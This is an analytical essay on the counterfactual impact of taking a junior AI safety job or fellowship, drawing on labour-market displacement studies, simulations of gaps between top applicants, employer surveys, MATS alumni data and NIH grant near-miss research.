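The growth in jobs doesn't prove that applicants caused it. Recent advances in AI have drawn in new researchers and new donors at the same time, and the donors might have given as much if half as many people had applied. Kidd also complains that grantmakers have sometimes held back young organisations because they consider fast growth risky. A 2022 memo arguing against building a mass movement, for fear of diluting the field's quality, seems to have had some influence. If Kidd is right, plenty of capable people were available, but their availability did not attract funding.

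On the other hand, funders can only pay for more researchers if there are people to hire. An organisation seeking a grant to double in size has a better case if it has a strong waiting list, and a donor choosing between AI safety and another cause may well ask whether the field can use the money. A reasonable guess is that a junior technical researcher who is good enough to be hired adds between 0.1 and 0.4 of a job within a few years. The figure is probably near zero in the first year, and even lower for people who would be near the bottom of any list of offers.

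### What happened to other job seekers in France

Economists have tested whether helping some job seekers makes others less likely to find work. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) studied a French programme for graduates under 30 who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. Private agencies gave each participant weekly meetings with a personal adviser, and earned most of their fee only if the person found a lasting job and kept it.

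An ordinary trial would compare people who were offered help with their neighbours who weren't. If the first group took jobs from the second, the neighbours' loss would make the programme look more successful than it was. The economists therefore randomised twice. They sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar markets, and within each group drew lots to decide whether agencies would offer help to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the eligible people in each market. They then chose at random who in each market would get the offer. The markets with no programme showed how job seekers would have done if nobody had been helped.

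Eight months later, among people who had been out of work at the start, those offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than those in the same areas who were not offered it. But those not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than people in areas without the programme, so nearly all of the apparent benefit came from other job seekers' losses. Compared with people in areas without the programme, those offered it were only 0.3 points more likely to have a long-term job, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

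About a third of the people offered the programme took part. Comparing them with their neighbours would give 57 extra jobs per 1,000 participants, while comparing them with people in areas without the programme gives 36. For every 1,000 participants, there were about 2,300 other job seekers in the same areas, and Crépon and colleagues estimate that 48 of them missed out on a job because of the programme. On these figures, the programme destroyed slightly more jobs than it created, though the margin of error is wide enough to allow a modest net gain.

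The losses were largest in areas of high unemployment during the 2008 recession, where people who were not offered the programme were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than people in comparable areas with no programme. The economists explain this with a model in which each extra worker is worth less to a firm than the last, because some other input, such as management, is fixed in the short run. More effective job search then mostly changes who gets hired. AI safety organisations that are short of supervisors are in much the same position as the firms in this model.

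The result is less solid than its fame suggests. The estimate of 2.1 points was only marginally statistically significant, and the losses didn't clearly grow as more people in an area got help, as they should have if displacement was the cause. The losses also appeared mainly among men, which the economists couldn't explain. But a similar experiment in Sweden makes the finding more credible. In *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?*, Cheung, Egebark and colleagues (2025) also randomised at two levels, and found that job-search help reduced unemployment among those who got it but displaced others. Their overall conclusion depended on how much firms reacted.

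In AI safety, the closest equivalent to the French programme is coaching for applications and interviews. If a fellowship fills all its places, a coach who gets one person in has probably kept another out. A new entrant is somewhat different, because the French programme made existing job seekers more competitive without adding anyone to the workforce. But in both cases the outcome depends on whether employers create jobs when they have more good candidates, and French employers created few or none within eight months.

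AI safety organisations could create more jobs in response to extra applicants over several years, especially while funding is growing. The French losses were also temporary. By 12 months, people with and without offers were about equally likely to have a long-term job. Displacement in AI safety could last longer, because someone who misses several fellowships in a row may give up on the field, whereas a graduate who missed one office job in Lille could find another a few months later.

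More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, about 30% of them to the United States, according to a summary by the NBER, an American economics research organisation. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that the Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet research became less productive. More of them moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' work made up for the loss, but there was no sign that they had greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

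This case is closer to AI safety in that it concerns people competing for research posts, and it shows that displacement can last. But the émigrés were accomplished mathematicians entering an old discipline whose universities had a fairly stable number of jobs, whereas AI safety is young and its budget has grown quickly. Their experience is a better guide to what would happen if that growth stopped than to what happens now.

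### Entrants who create places

The formula can't give an answer above one because it treats all workers as alike, but someone who makes it possible to employ others can add more than one job.

A hypothetical supervisor takes a vacant post and directs three juniors. If there was a 30% chance that another suitable person would have filled the vacancy, and 60% of the junior posts are new to the field while the rest use money that would have paid for juniors elsewhere, the supervisor adds 0.7 × (1 + 3 × 0.6), or nearly two jobs. These numbers are invented, but a junior would have to do something very unusual to match that. The gain is much smaller if the supervisor leaves another safety organisation, because three juniors there may lose their supervisor. It is largest when the supervisor comes from a university or an ordinary technology company.

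A research manager can have a similar effect without directing any research. If one manager handles schedules and personnel problems for six supervisors, and this lets three of them each take on another junior, the manager has made room for three people. The organisation still has to find the money to pay them.

Founders can add the most jobs, and Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives them too little credit. Research brings more status, better pay and easier access to advisers than founding does, so talented people who might have founded organisations become researchers instead. Kidd also thinks that the cautious, theoretical people who worry most about AI are seldom the type to start companies. Kidd wants the field to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in eight years. At the present 25% a year, it would grow sixfold. Kidd's target would need 33% to 78%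 a year, and Kidd doubts that organisations can reach that rate by adding one employee at a time.

Kidd acknowledges a conflict of interest, as the founder of an organisation that trains people for the field, and describes much of the post as "hot takes". A critic replied that anyone who only wants more people working on safety could join a large organisation such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind and help it recruit, since it can take on many people. This is hard to reconcile with what hiring managers told MATS about headcount rules and the shortage of supervisors, although the labs have grown very fast.

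The critic's other, more serious objection is that the market doesn't reward reducing the risk from AI. In most industries a founder who builds something useless runs out of customers, but a young founder with a vague interest in safety may end up selling the labs training environments that help them make more capable models. Kidd knew of only two startups from the safety community that had done this, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic answered that the business had only recently become profitable and that many more would follow. Another reader warned that multiplier effects are easy to overestimate, because the people a founder recruits tend to drift towards easier but unimportant problems.

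Counting jobs can't settle that disagreement, since ten people doing useless work count the same as ten doing good work. The count can also overstate what founders add. A new organisation with ten staff adds no jobs if its grant would otherwise have paid ten people elsewhere, and it may hire experienced researchers who were already supervising others. Founders add much more if they bring in money from outside the field and can supervise people themselves.

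Few juniors can start an organisation straight away, but some do later. MATS reports that 10% of its early participants became founders. If each organisation had two founders and six other staff, and three of those six jobs were new to the field, participants would have added an average of 0.15 jobs each by founding organisations. A participant can count this as a benefit of taking the place only to the extent that the next person on the waiting list would have been less likely to found an organisation.

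## How much better the chosen candidate is than the next

When an employer would fill a post anyway, a new hire improves the work only to the extent that they do it better than the runner-up would have. The size of this runner-up gap depends on how unequal the applicants are and how many of them the employer takes. The gap may be tiny in a crowded round, since the second-best of 500 applicants ought to be excellent too. But some employers say that losing their first choice is a serious setback even when hundreds of people have applied.

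### The best two applicants in a growing pool

Robert Wiblin compared the two views with a simple simulation in 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019). He used a spreadsheet to draw imaginary applicants at random from two distributions of ability. One was a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes height. The other was a log-normal distribution, in which most people have fairly low ability and a few have many times the average, as with income or citations of academic papers.

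When ability was normally distributed, the gap between the best two applicants shrank quickly as the pool grew and levelled out at about 0.3 standard deviations. When ability was log-normally distributed, the gap widened. A larger pool contains more people who are nearly as good as the best, but it is also more likely to contain someone far better than the rest. If ability is unequal enough, the second effect is stronger, so the top candidate is harder to replace in a larger pool.

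The inequality of a log-normal distribution depends on sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm. At a sigma of 0.4, a person at the 90th percentile is about 2.8 times as productive as one at the 10th. Wiblin found that, as more people apply, the gap between the chosen candidate and the next stays constant at this sigma, widens at higher values and narrows at lower ones.

The table gives the average gap, calculated directly from distributions of this kind. The normal row is in standard deviations, and the other rows are in multiples of the median applicant's output.

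| Distribution of ability | 10 applicants | 100 applicants | 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Log-normal, sigma 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Log-normal, sigma 1 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| Log-normal, sigma 1, imperfect selection | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Even with a sigma of 1, a larger applicant pool widens the gap between the best and second-best applicants only in absolute terms. The best applicant is typically 71% more productive than the second-best in a pool of ten, 43% more in a pool of 100, and 33% more in a pool of 1,000. The absolute gap still matters more to an employer, because it measures the work that would be lost by hiring the second-best applicant instead.

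The last row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the employer's scores and the logarithm of productivity, which is roughly how well applications seem to predict performance at MATS. The person with the top score is then often not the best, and the expected gap is much smaller and hardly grows with the size of the pool. Whether a larger pool makes the top candidate harder to replace now depends on the correlation multiplied by sigma, so with a correlation of 0.5, sigma has to be above 0.8 for this to happen.

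Wiblin also added measurement error, which, as expected, made the gaps smaller. But the error was mild, typically multiplying a person's true productivity by between 0.4 and 2.2, which would leave a correlation of around 0.9 if sigma were 1. Wiblin guessed that error would shrink every gap by about the same factor, but in the table it removes about two-thirds of the gap with ten applicants and six-sevenths with 1,000.

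The runner-up gap also determines how much one more application benefits the employer. If the newcomer is as good as the others on average, they have a one in *n* chance of being the best of *n* applicants, in which case they beat the runner-up by the gap. The expected benefit is therefore the gap divided by *n*. Wiblin suggested that when ability is very unequal, the 1,000th applicant could be almost as useful as the 100th. With a sigma of 1 and perfect selection, the 1,000th is about a sixth as useful, so ability would have to be far more unequal than that for the suggestion to be true.

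### The limits of the model

Wiblin was highly unsure whether the analysis applies to real hiring, mainly because it isn't clear which distribution of output is right. Some evidence suggested that output is normally distributed even in complex jobs such as medicine. Wiblin suspected that output is more unequal in academic research, but noted that measures such as citations probably exaggerate the differences.

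Ability may vary much less among applicants than across the population, because people who would be terrible at a job rarely apply and the most talented are often looking for something more senior. This probably matters for junior posts in AI safety, since researchers who are already outstanding can apply directly to a lab team instead of a fellowship.

The simulation also assumes that late applicants are as good as early ones. An employer that searches for longer will do better than the model predicts if the best people are busy and need persuading, and worse if the most suitable people apply first. Wiblin didn't know which was more common, though 80,000 Hours had often found that the best candidates needed strong encouragement.

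The model also leaves out the effort of applying, which stays the same as the pool grows, while the standard needed to be chosen rises. To have a 10% chance of being the best, an applicant must be about 0.75 standard deviations above average in a pool of ten (Wiblin gives 1) and 2 above average in a pool of 100. So a wide gap between the top candidates can justify a long search by the employer without making it worthwhile for everyone to apply.

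### One hire, ten hires or a cohort of 126

One organisation, which was trying to hire ten people at once, told Wiblin that it found it hard to choose between many similarly good candidates, the opposite of what others had reported. In the log-normal simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. An organisation that hires one person at a time also ends up choosing between similar candidates if it hires faster than new applicants arrive, because it takes the best ones first.

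An exponential distribution makes the arithmetic simple. It has a longer upper tail than a bell curve, but a shorter one than a log-normal distribution. If candidates are numbered from the best downwards, then on average:

**Gap between candidate *k* and the next = average ability ÷ *k*.**

This follows from an unusual property of the exponential distribution. Among the people above any given level, the average distance above that level equals the average ability of the whole pool. The leads of the top *k* people over candidate *k* + 1 are like *k* fresh draws from the original distribution, and the smallest of them, which belongs to candidate *k*, averages one *k*th of that average ability.

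The gap between the last person hired and the first person rejected doesn't depend on the number of applicants. If an employer hires one person, that person is better than the runner-up by the average ability of an applicant, whether 50 people applied or 5,000. If it hires ten, the gap is a tenth of that amount. MATS made 126 offers in summer 2026, and for a cohort of that size the gap is 1/126 of average ability, or 0.8%. Wiblin's figure for the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates is a twentieth, smaller than the tenth that an exponential distribution gives, because a log-normal distribution puts more of the inequality at the very top.

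However, the last person hired is a special case. If the best fellow in a cohort withdraws, the second-best is already in it, so the place goes to the first person on the waiting list. The table shows how much a programme loses, in multiples of average ability, when it replaces different people this way.

| People hired | Replacing the last hire | Replacing an average hire | Replacing the best hire |
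|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 126 | 0.008 | 1 | 5.4 |

A large fellowship can therefore lose almost nothing if its lowest-ranked fellow drops out and a great deal if its best one does. The gap at the cutoff may not apply to an applicant who expects to be about average among those admitted. But these figures assume selectors can rank people perfectly. They can't, so the real differences in the last two columns will be much smaller.

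A cohort of 126 may also be less like one large round than it appears, because MATS mentors rank applicants for their own projects and often disagree about them. A mentor who wants one fellow and finds only two suitable people is like an employer making a single hire. So an applicant with rare skills could be hard for one mentor to replace, even if many people on the waiting list look just as strong overall.

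### How unequal researchers are

No study seems to have measured how much output varies among AI safety researchers. Mentors have rated MATS fellows on a ten-point scale, but those ratings can't show whether one person produces twenty times as much as another. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of research.

*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) made the case for extreme inequality in performance prominent. It examined 198 sets of data on researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The largest part covered 490,185 researchers in 54 academic fields, measured by how many papers each published in the field's top five journals between January 2000 and June 2009. In all 54 fields, the data fitted a power law better than a bell curve. A power law has such a long tail that a handful of people can produce most of the output.

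Fitting the data better than a bell curve was an easy test. The count included only people who had published at least once in a top journal, so it left out everyone who had tried and failed. Most papers also have several authors, and each got full credit, so a senior scientist whose name goes on everything from a large laboratory would look extraordinarily productive.

*On the Distribution of Job Performance* (Beck, Beatty and Sackett, 2014) replied that the measures may have caused the extreme results. It sets out seven conditions that a measure should meet to be suitable for judging how performance varies, including that it should reflect what people do and combine many different behaviours. A count of papers in five journals depends on editors and luck as well as the researcher, and ignores most of the job.

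Supervisors' ratings cover more of the job but have the opposite fault. O'Boyle and Aguinis excluded them because organisations often tell managers to fit their ratings to a bell curve, or adjust the ratings afterwards so that they do. *Evaluating Indicators of Job Performance* (Chambers, 2016) found that managers' ratings fitted a normal curve while objective measures fitted an exponential one.

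Aguinis later helped revise the power-law claim. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared how well seven distributions fit 229 datasets, including the same 54 research fields. A pure power law fit best in only five. In three-quarters of the datasets, the best fit was either an exponential distribution or a power law with a cutoff, which begins like a power law but has far fewer extreme values. The paper illustrated how much the shape matters with examples of 1,000 simulated people each.

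| Shape | Output from the top tenth | Lead of the best over the second-best |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | 99.5% | 665% |
| Power law with a weak cutoff | 92% | 54% |
| Power law with a strong cutoff | 64% | 67% |
| Log-normal, sigma 2 | 74% | 20% |
| Exponential | 33% | 19% |

The last column comes from one random sample for each shape, so chance affects it a lot. A log-normal distribution with a sigma of 2 typically gives a lead of about 78% among 1,000 people, compared with 20% in this sample.

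For researchers, Joo and colleagues' results favour the log-normal distribution more than the headline result suggests. Without tie-breaking rules, they could identify a single best shape in only 13 of the 54 fields, and nine of those were log-normal, including mathematics and statistics. Computer science was one of the undecided fields. They assigned it to a power law with a cutoff by a rule that prefers less flexible shapes, which counts against the log-normal.

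Several other studies agree. *Economic returns of research* reports that Shockley found a log-normal distribution in 1957 among 88 research staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and that a very unequal log-normal distribution is easy to mistake for a power law. *Zipf's law and log-normal distributions in measures of scientific output across fields* (2010) reports that Slovenian researchers' citation records were log-normal overall, but exponential in chemistry and at one large institute. In *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026), a log-normal distribution fitted the productivity of a group of highly productive researchers much better than a power law did.

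We would expect a log-normal distribution if several factors multiply together. Suppose a good result needs a well-chosen problem, a sound experiment, working code, a correct analysis and a clear paper. Someone who is 30% better than a colleague at each of the five would produce 3.7 times as much (1.3 to the fifth power).

Sigma matters as much as the shape of the distribution. *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (2024) cites a finding that 12% of Italian scientists produced 35% of the country's research output. A log-normal distribution with a sigma of 0.8 would give that result, but an exponential distribution would give the top 12% about 37%, so the figure fits either shape.

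*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) estimates researchers' productivity, rather than the number of papers they publish, and finds that it differs by roughly a factor of ten. If that is the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles, sigma would be about 0.9. The paper compares this with a 1968 study in which some programmers finished coding tasks up to ten times as fast as others.

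Differences in past output still exaggerate how much an employer would lose by choosing the runner-up, because they partly reflect luck and advantages that people gain after being chosen. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) describes a model that reproduces the impact of about 2,900 physicists' work by multiplying luck by a stable personal factor, but warns against treating that factor as ability. It also cites a study in which applicants who narrowly won a grant later received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly lost.

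Applicants who narrowly missed the grant might have done just as well with it. Similarly, a MATS fellow who later becomes a leading researcher may owe some of that success to the mentor and contacts the fellowship provided, and the next person on the list would have had those too if selected.

If sigma is about 0.8 and the correlation between scores and productivity is 0.5, their product is 0.4, Wiblin's turning point. Extra applicants then barely change the expected gap, and the highest-scoring of 100 applicants should be about 15% more productive than the second. This is a rough guess for a single research post. The gap would be smaller if applicants are more alike than established scientists, and larger if the job needs an unusual mix of skills.

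### What employers say their first choice is worth

Another approach is to ask employers. For Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, 25 people at a meeting of effective altruism leaders imagined a typical hiring round at their organisation. They estimated how much money would make up for getting their second choice instead of their first, and how much would make up for leaving the post empty.

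| Amount needed to make up for | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the second choice (median) | $50,000 | $225,000 |
| Getting the second choice (mean) | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the post empty (mean) | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few people gave very large figures. Answers typically ranged over a factor of 100 to 1,000, though some of that spread may reflect real differences between organisations.

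Based on the mean answers, an organisation loses about a third as much by hiring its second choice as by hiring nobody. The typical respondent saw a smaller loss from hiring the second choice. When Rethink Priorities compared each person's two answers, the median ratio of the loss from hiring nobody to the loss from hiring the second choice was five for junior posts and four for senior ones. A typical second choice would therefore still provide about 80% of the first choice's value in a junior post and 75% in a senior one.

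The junior median of $50,000 could be reasonable. By a rule of thumb in industrial psychology, one standard deviation of performance is worth at least 40% of salary a year, or $32,000 for a job that pays $80,000. The best of 100 normally distributed applicants beats the second by 0.36 standard deviations, which is worth about $11,500 a year, or $35,000 over three years. Imperfect selection might halve this. To justify the median, a standard deviation must then be worth more than the 40% minimum, or the work must be worth more than its salary. Employers at charities may well believe both, but the mean of $88,737 is harder to justify.

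In *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024*, OllieBase (2024) expected about 40 attendees who led organisations and projects that build the effective altruism community, so these respondents weren't a sample of AI safety employers. The organisers focused particularly on branding and funding when choosing attendees. Some of the attendees' organisations work partly on AI safety, but they hire many people to run events, communications and operations, and often want staff who share the movement's ideas. That preference could make good substitutes scarcer than they are for a junior research post.

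Rethink Priorities sent a shorter version of the survey to other organisations and got only seven replies, too few to show whether the answers apply more widely. People at the forum had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some said afterwards that they had felt rushed and found the questions very hard. Earlier surveys gave figures above $1 million for junior staff and $7 million for senior staff, but those were for losing an existing employee for three years, with no allowance for a replacement.

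Rethink Priorities also noticed that the median value of a junior second choice, at $95,000, may be close to what it costs to hire someone, so an employer might prefer to leave the post empty if its first choice says no. In that case, the first choice displaces nobody and contributes much more than the $50,000 gap.

### Hiring staff and their critics

The main recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism, who had worked on its hiring for more than six years, couldn't remember the top two candidates ever being indistinguishable. In a round under way at the time, the recruiter thought the leading candidate might be twice as valuable as the next. In many other rounds, the gap had been so wide that the organisation hired nobody when it couldn't get its first choice, and work it considered important didn't get done.

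By contrast, someone who mostly hired for operations posts elsewhere found that hiring below senior level usually ended in a fairly arbitrary choice between several people who all seemed good. Another manager guessed that for about 15 of roughly 20 operations hires, there was an alternative who seemed worth hiring. The difference between these accounts may come more from the employers' requirements than from the managers' opinions. The Centre for Effective Altruism puts a lot of weight on whether people share its values and culture, and each such requirement rules out some potential substitutes.

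Critics accept that employers see large gaps between candidates but doubt that the gaps are real. One pointed out that, based on the survey's mean answers, an organisation should be as happy with its first choice working about two-thirds of the week as with its second choice working full-time. That seems implausible for most junior jobs. Based on the typical respondent's answers, the first choice working four days would be worth as much as the second choice working five, which is easier to believe.

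The critics also suspect some bias. Managers answer such a question after seeing their first choices do good work, but they know little about the runners-up. Organisations also have reasons to describe their staff as irreplaceable, since it makes the staff look impressive and encourages people to apply. One of the survey's authors guessed that if the valuations are misleading, it is more because managers wanted to give a socially acceptable answer than because the question confused them.

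Selection error is another reason to discount the gap recruiters see between candidates. If scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of productivity, a candidate who looks twice as good as the next should be only about 41% better on average. Recruiters may already allow for this, but they probably have little evidence on how much to allow.

Employers could collect some of this evidence. When a first choice declines and the second choice takes the job, the organisation could record this and later compare the performance of people hired this way with that of first choices in similar posts. If the two groups performed about equally well, the gaps recruiters perceive would be mostly noise. An organisation that hires three people a year would need to pool its records with other organisations to learn much.

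The discount should be largest for junior posts, because juniors have done less work that an employer can judge, their duties are more standard, and more people can do them. One manager of researchers in the effective altruism movement could name tens or perhaps hundreds of people worth hiring to do research, but had much more trouble finding anyone able to set a strategy and carry it out alone. For an ordinary junior research job with one vacancy, a reasonable guess is that the chosen candidate is 10% to 25% more productive than the runner-up. The difference between the last applicant accepted to a large fellowship and the first one rejected is close to zero, unless a particular mentor has few suitable applicants.

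A person with an offer can get a better estimate than these averages by asking the employer. The recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism encouraged candidates who worry about being replaceable to ask, and said the organisation would generally be happy to tell them if it had another candidate it liked about as much. An employer that wants someone to accept has a reason to exaggerate how much better they are than the next candidate, so asking whether it has a particular second person in mind is more useful than asking how large the gap is.

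## What displaced and rejected applicants do instead

A runner-up who misses out on a job usually looks for another one, which might otherwise have gone to somebody else. Taking a job can therefore displace several people in turn, and the total effect depends mostly on what the last of them does instead.

### Following a chain to its end

Suppose Anna gets a fellowship place that would otherwise have gone to Ben. Ben joins a second programme, where he displaces Carla. Carla joins a third and displaces David, who has no other offers. For simplicity, assume each person's output would be the same in any of the three programmes. Anna would produce 10 units of useful research, Ben 9.5, Carla 9.2 and David 9. Without the fellowship, Anna would do something worth 2. All these numbers are invented.

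With Anna, the three programmes produce 10 + 9.5 + 9.2 = 28.7 units. Without her, they have Ben, Carla and David, who produce 27.7. Ben and Carla only move to different programmes, so the gain of one unit is the difference between Anna and David. In effect, Anna replaces David, who is at the end of the chain, even though Ben was the runner-up.

The rest depends on what David does instead. The table applies the formula for net contribution to two possible outcomes, adjusting Ben's value elsewhere for the displacements that follow.

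| What David does | Anna in role | Ben in role | Ben elsewhere, adjusted | Anna elsewhere | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills a safety job that would have stayed empty | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Gives up and does nothing useful | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |

In the first ending, the field gains one more researcher, so Anna adds as much as if her place would otherwise have stayed empty. In the second, the field has replaced David with someone slightly better and lost whatever Anna would have done instead. If one chain in ten reached an empty post and the rest ended with somebody giving up, the average would be −0.1. If four in ten reached one, it would be 2.6. Those proportions match the earlier guess that a good junior adds between 0.1 and 0.4 of a job.

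If David instead did unsupervised research worth 3 units, Anna's contribution would be 2 units. If he took a job making models more capable, and we counted the harm as −3 units, her contribution would be −4.

### Where fellows go

Most career data cover people who got in. For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles, mostly from LinkedIn, of people from nine fellowships that can lead straight to a job, including MATS, ERA, Pivotal and the governance fellowship GovAI. About 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay produced this figure quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement to decide which jobs counted, and describes it as a rough indication.

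By Clay's estimate, the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. A commenter pointed out that Clay had found 218 people from MATS, which claims 446 alumni, and suspected that those who had left the field were less likely to mention the fellowship. If 80% of the 218 work in AI safety but only half of the others do, the share among all 446 is about 65%. On the other hand, some senior people may have removed MATS from their profiles to get fewer unwanted messages. MATS reports that about 80% of all its alumni work in AI safety, so the people Clay didn't find may not be very different, unless MATS also had trouble tracing those who left.

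In Clay's data, 12.4% of fellows had already done another fellowship and 11.1% did another afterwards. If the first figure held across 2,000 places, about 250 would go to people who had already done a fellowship. The share going on to another fellowship was 20.2% at ERA and 6.9% at MATS, so ERA seems to serve partly as preparation for other programmes. A commenter compared repeat fellowships to students doing several internships, which may be good for the student, but each repeat takes a place that another applicant could have had.

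The career figures are also weak evidence of what the fellowships caused, because the programmes choose people who already want to work in the field and have a good chance of finding a job there. A programme's prestige may also help a fellow get a job over an equally good applicant, which raises the programme's success rate without adding a researcher to the field.

In a survey in the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni how it had helped them, and 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Skills were the most common answer, but the other three combined were mentioned more than twice as often. Connections and references can be useful to the field by helping employers find the right person, but they are also partly advantages over other applicants, whereas better skills increase the amount of good work done.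 MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and treats the results as an upper bound.

### What fellows would have done without the place

At the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its fellows what they would most likely have been doing that winter if MATS didn't exist.

| Most likely alternative | Share of fellows |
|---|---|
| Alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
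| A job at a technology company, not on alignment | 21% |
| Alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Taking classes | 13% |

At least 37% expected to do alignment research anyway. One fellow would have gone to Astra or, failing that, continued doctoral research. This fellow would probably have taken someone else's place at Astra, so the answer describes the first step in a chain of displacements.

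As a rough calculation, suppose mentored research is worth as much as a fellow's work, unmentored research is worth 40% as much, and everything else is worth nothing. The average fellow's alternative would then be worth about 23% of the fellowship. The 40% is a guess, and some people taking classes or working at technology companies were presumably building skills they would use later.

Applicants near the cutoff are hard to tell apart, so these answers are also a reasonable first guess at what a narrowly rejected applicant does. The answers may be too optimistic, because the fellows were imagining a winter without MATS and had not just been rejected. If Anna and Ben have equally good alternatives, the last two terms of the formula cancel, leaving only the difference in how well they would do in the role.

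In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes replied to an earlier MATS survey about the results of taking part. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Since joining MATS, 68% had published alignment research, and 78% of respondents said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. MATS combined those two answers, and "possibly" is a weak claim. One respondent said that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, would not exist without MATS.

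Even if all these answers are right, they compare having MATS with not having it. That helps a donor decide whether to fund the programme, but an applicant needs to compare taking the place with leaving it to the next person on the list.

### What happens to people who don't get in

Many rejected applicants apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* finds that 26% of the people who applied for summer 2026 had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers, so returning applicants made up 46% of those ranked.

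MATS concludes that most of this advantage comes from getting through the early stages, but its figures for the empirical track suggest that the mentors' decisions mattered slightly more there. On that track, returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely as first-timers to reach the mentors and, once there, 1.8 times as likely to get a ranking. The two groups' average central scores at that point were almost the same, at 2.51 for returning applicants and 2.44 for first-timers. Perhaps the mentors saw improvements that the score didn't reflect, or already knew some of the returning applicants.

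Not everyone who returned had been rejected before. According to a comment on Clay's post, about 10% of each MATS cohort has already done MATS once. Rejected applicants who had come close or improved a lot are also probably more likely to reapply. The figures show that rejection often isn't final, but for these reasons they don't show that an average rejected applicant would have a 15% chance next time.

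An applicant who is narrowly rejected and gets in six months later loses only half a year. But if the next round also has more good applicants than places, this person displaces someone else. Reapplying mostly passes the loss on to a later applicant, although it does keep someone in the field who might otherwise have left.

Much less is known about people who don't come back. By informal accounts, many take ordinary software jobs, live on short grants while they study, or start a master's degree or doctorate in the hope of returning better qualified. Nobody seems to have counted how many follow each route.

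Most of the stories that rejected applicants share online are encouraging. One applicant describes in *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* how they applied to seven programmes and were rejected several times before MATS accepted them. They later gave a spotlight talk at the MATS symposium. A commenter on *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships* had been rejected for every fellowship and scholarship they had applied for over at least five years, yet was advising decision-makers at large technology organisations on AI safety. However, people who gave up are less likely to stay on these forums and describe what happened.

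*New talent is coming to AI safety* reports less encouraging findings from interviews with 18 professionals who were trying to move into the field. Seven felt they couldn't keep investing in the move. Five had focused on independent projects, such as a consultancy. The interviewees averaged about 15 years of experience, so they are a poor guide to recent graduates, who may have fewer family responsibilities but also smaller savings.

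No good figure exists for how many rejected applicants go to work on AI capabilities, meaning research that makes models more powerful. In the 2024 survey, only one of the 72 MATS alumni (1.4%) gave this as their current work. MATS names two more who replied too late to be in the results. Rejected applicants might do it more often, since they have fewer offers from safety teams. If the rate were five times as high, at 7%, and each of these people did as much harm as a fellow does good, the average value of a rejected applicant's alternative would fall by 7% of a fellow's output. The harm would have to be several times larger to dominate the calculation.

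No published study seems to compare people just above and just below the cutoff of an AI safety fellowship. MATS could run one by following the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list and the 63 lowest-ranked people who received offers. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other were working in AI safety two years later, the difference would probably not be due to chance, but a gap of ten percentage points easily could be. Studying several cohorts would give a clearer answer. MATS would also have to account for anyone on the waiting list who got a late offer.

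### Near misses in science funding

The closest evidence comes from research grants. Reviewers score the applications, and the funder pays for those above a cutoff. Scientists who score just above or just below the cutoff should be nearly alike before the decision, so later differences between them are probably due to whether they got the grant.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) used records from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, to compare early-career scientists who narrowly missed a standard research grant with those who narrowly won one. A near miss predicted a more than 10% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. Yet over the next ten years, the scientists who narrowly missed published work with substantially more impact than those who narrowly won.

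Some of that advantage could arise because the weaker scientists left. If performance follows a bell curve, removing the weakest tenth of a group raises the average of the rest by about 0.2 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues found that the advantage seemed too large for these departures to explain fully, and concluded that the setback itself appeared to improve the work of those who persevered.

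A fellowship rejection may not bring the same benefit. Applicants for NIH grants generally already have a research post and can keep working while they revise their proposal, whereas a rejected fellowship applicant may have no research job at all. That makes giving up more likely, so AI safety could plausibly lose more than one in ten rejected applicants too. But a fellowship is a much smaller award than a multi-year grant, and applicants can usually try for another within months, which could make them less likely to give up. Some of the people who left the NIH system may also have stayed in science by moving to a company or another funder.

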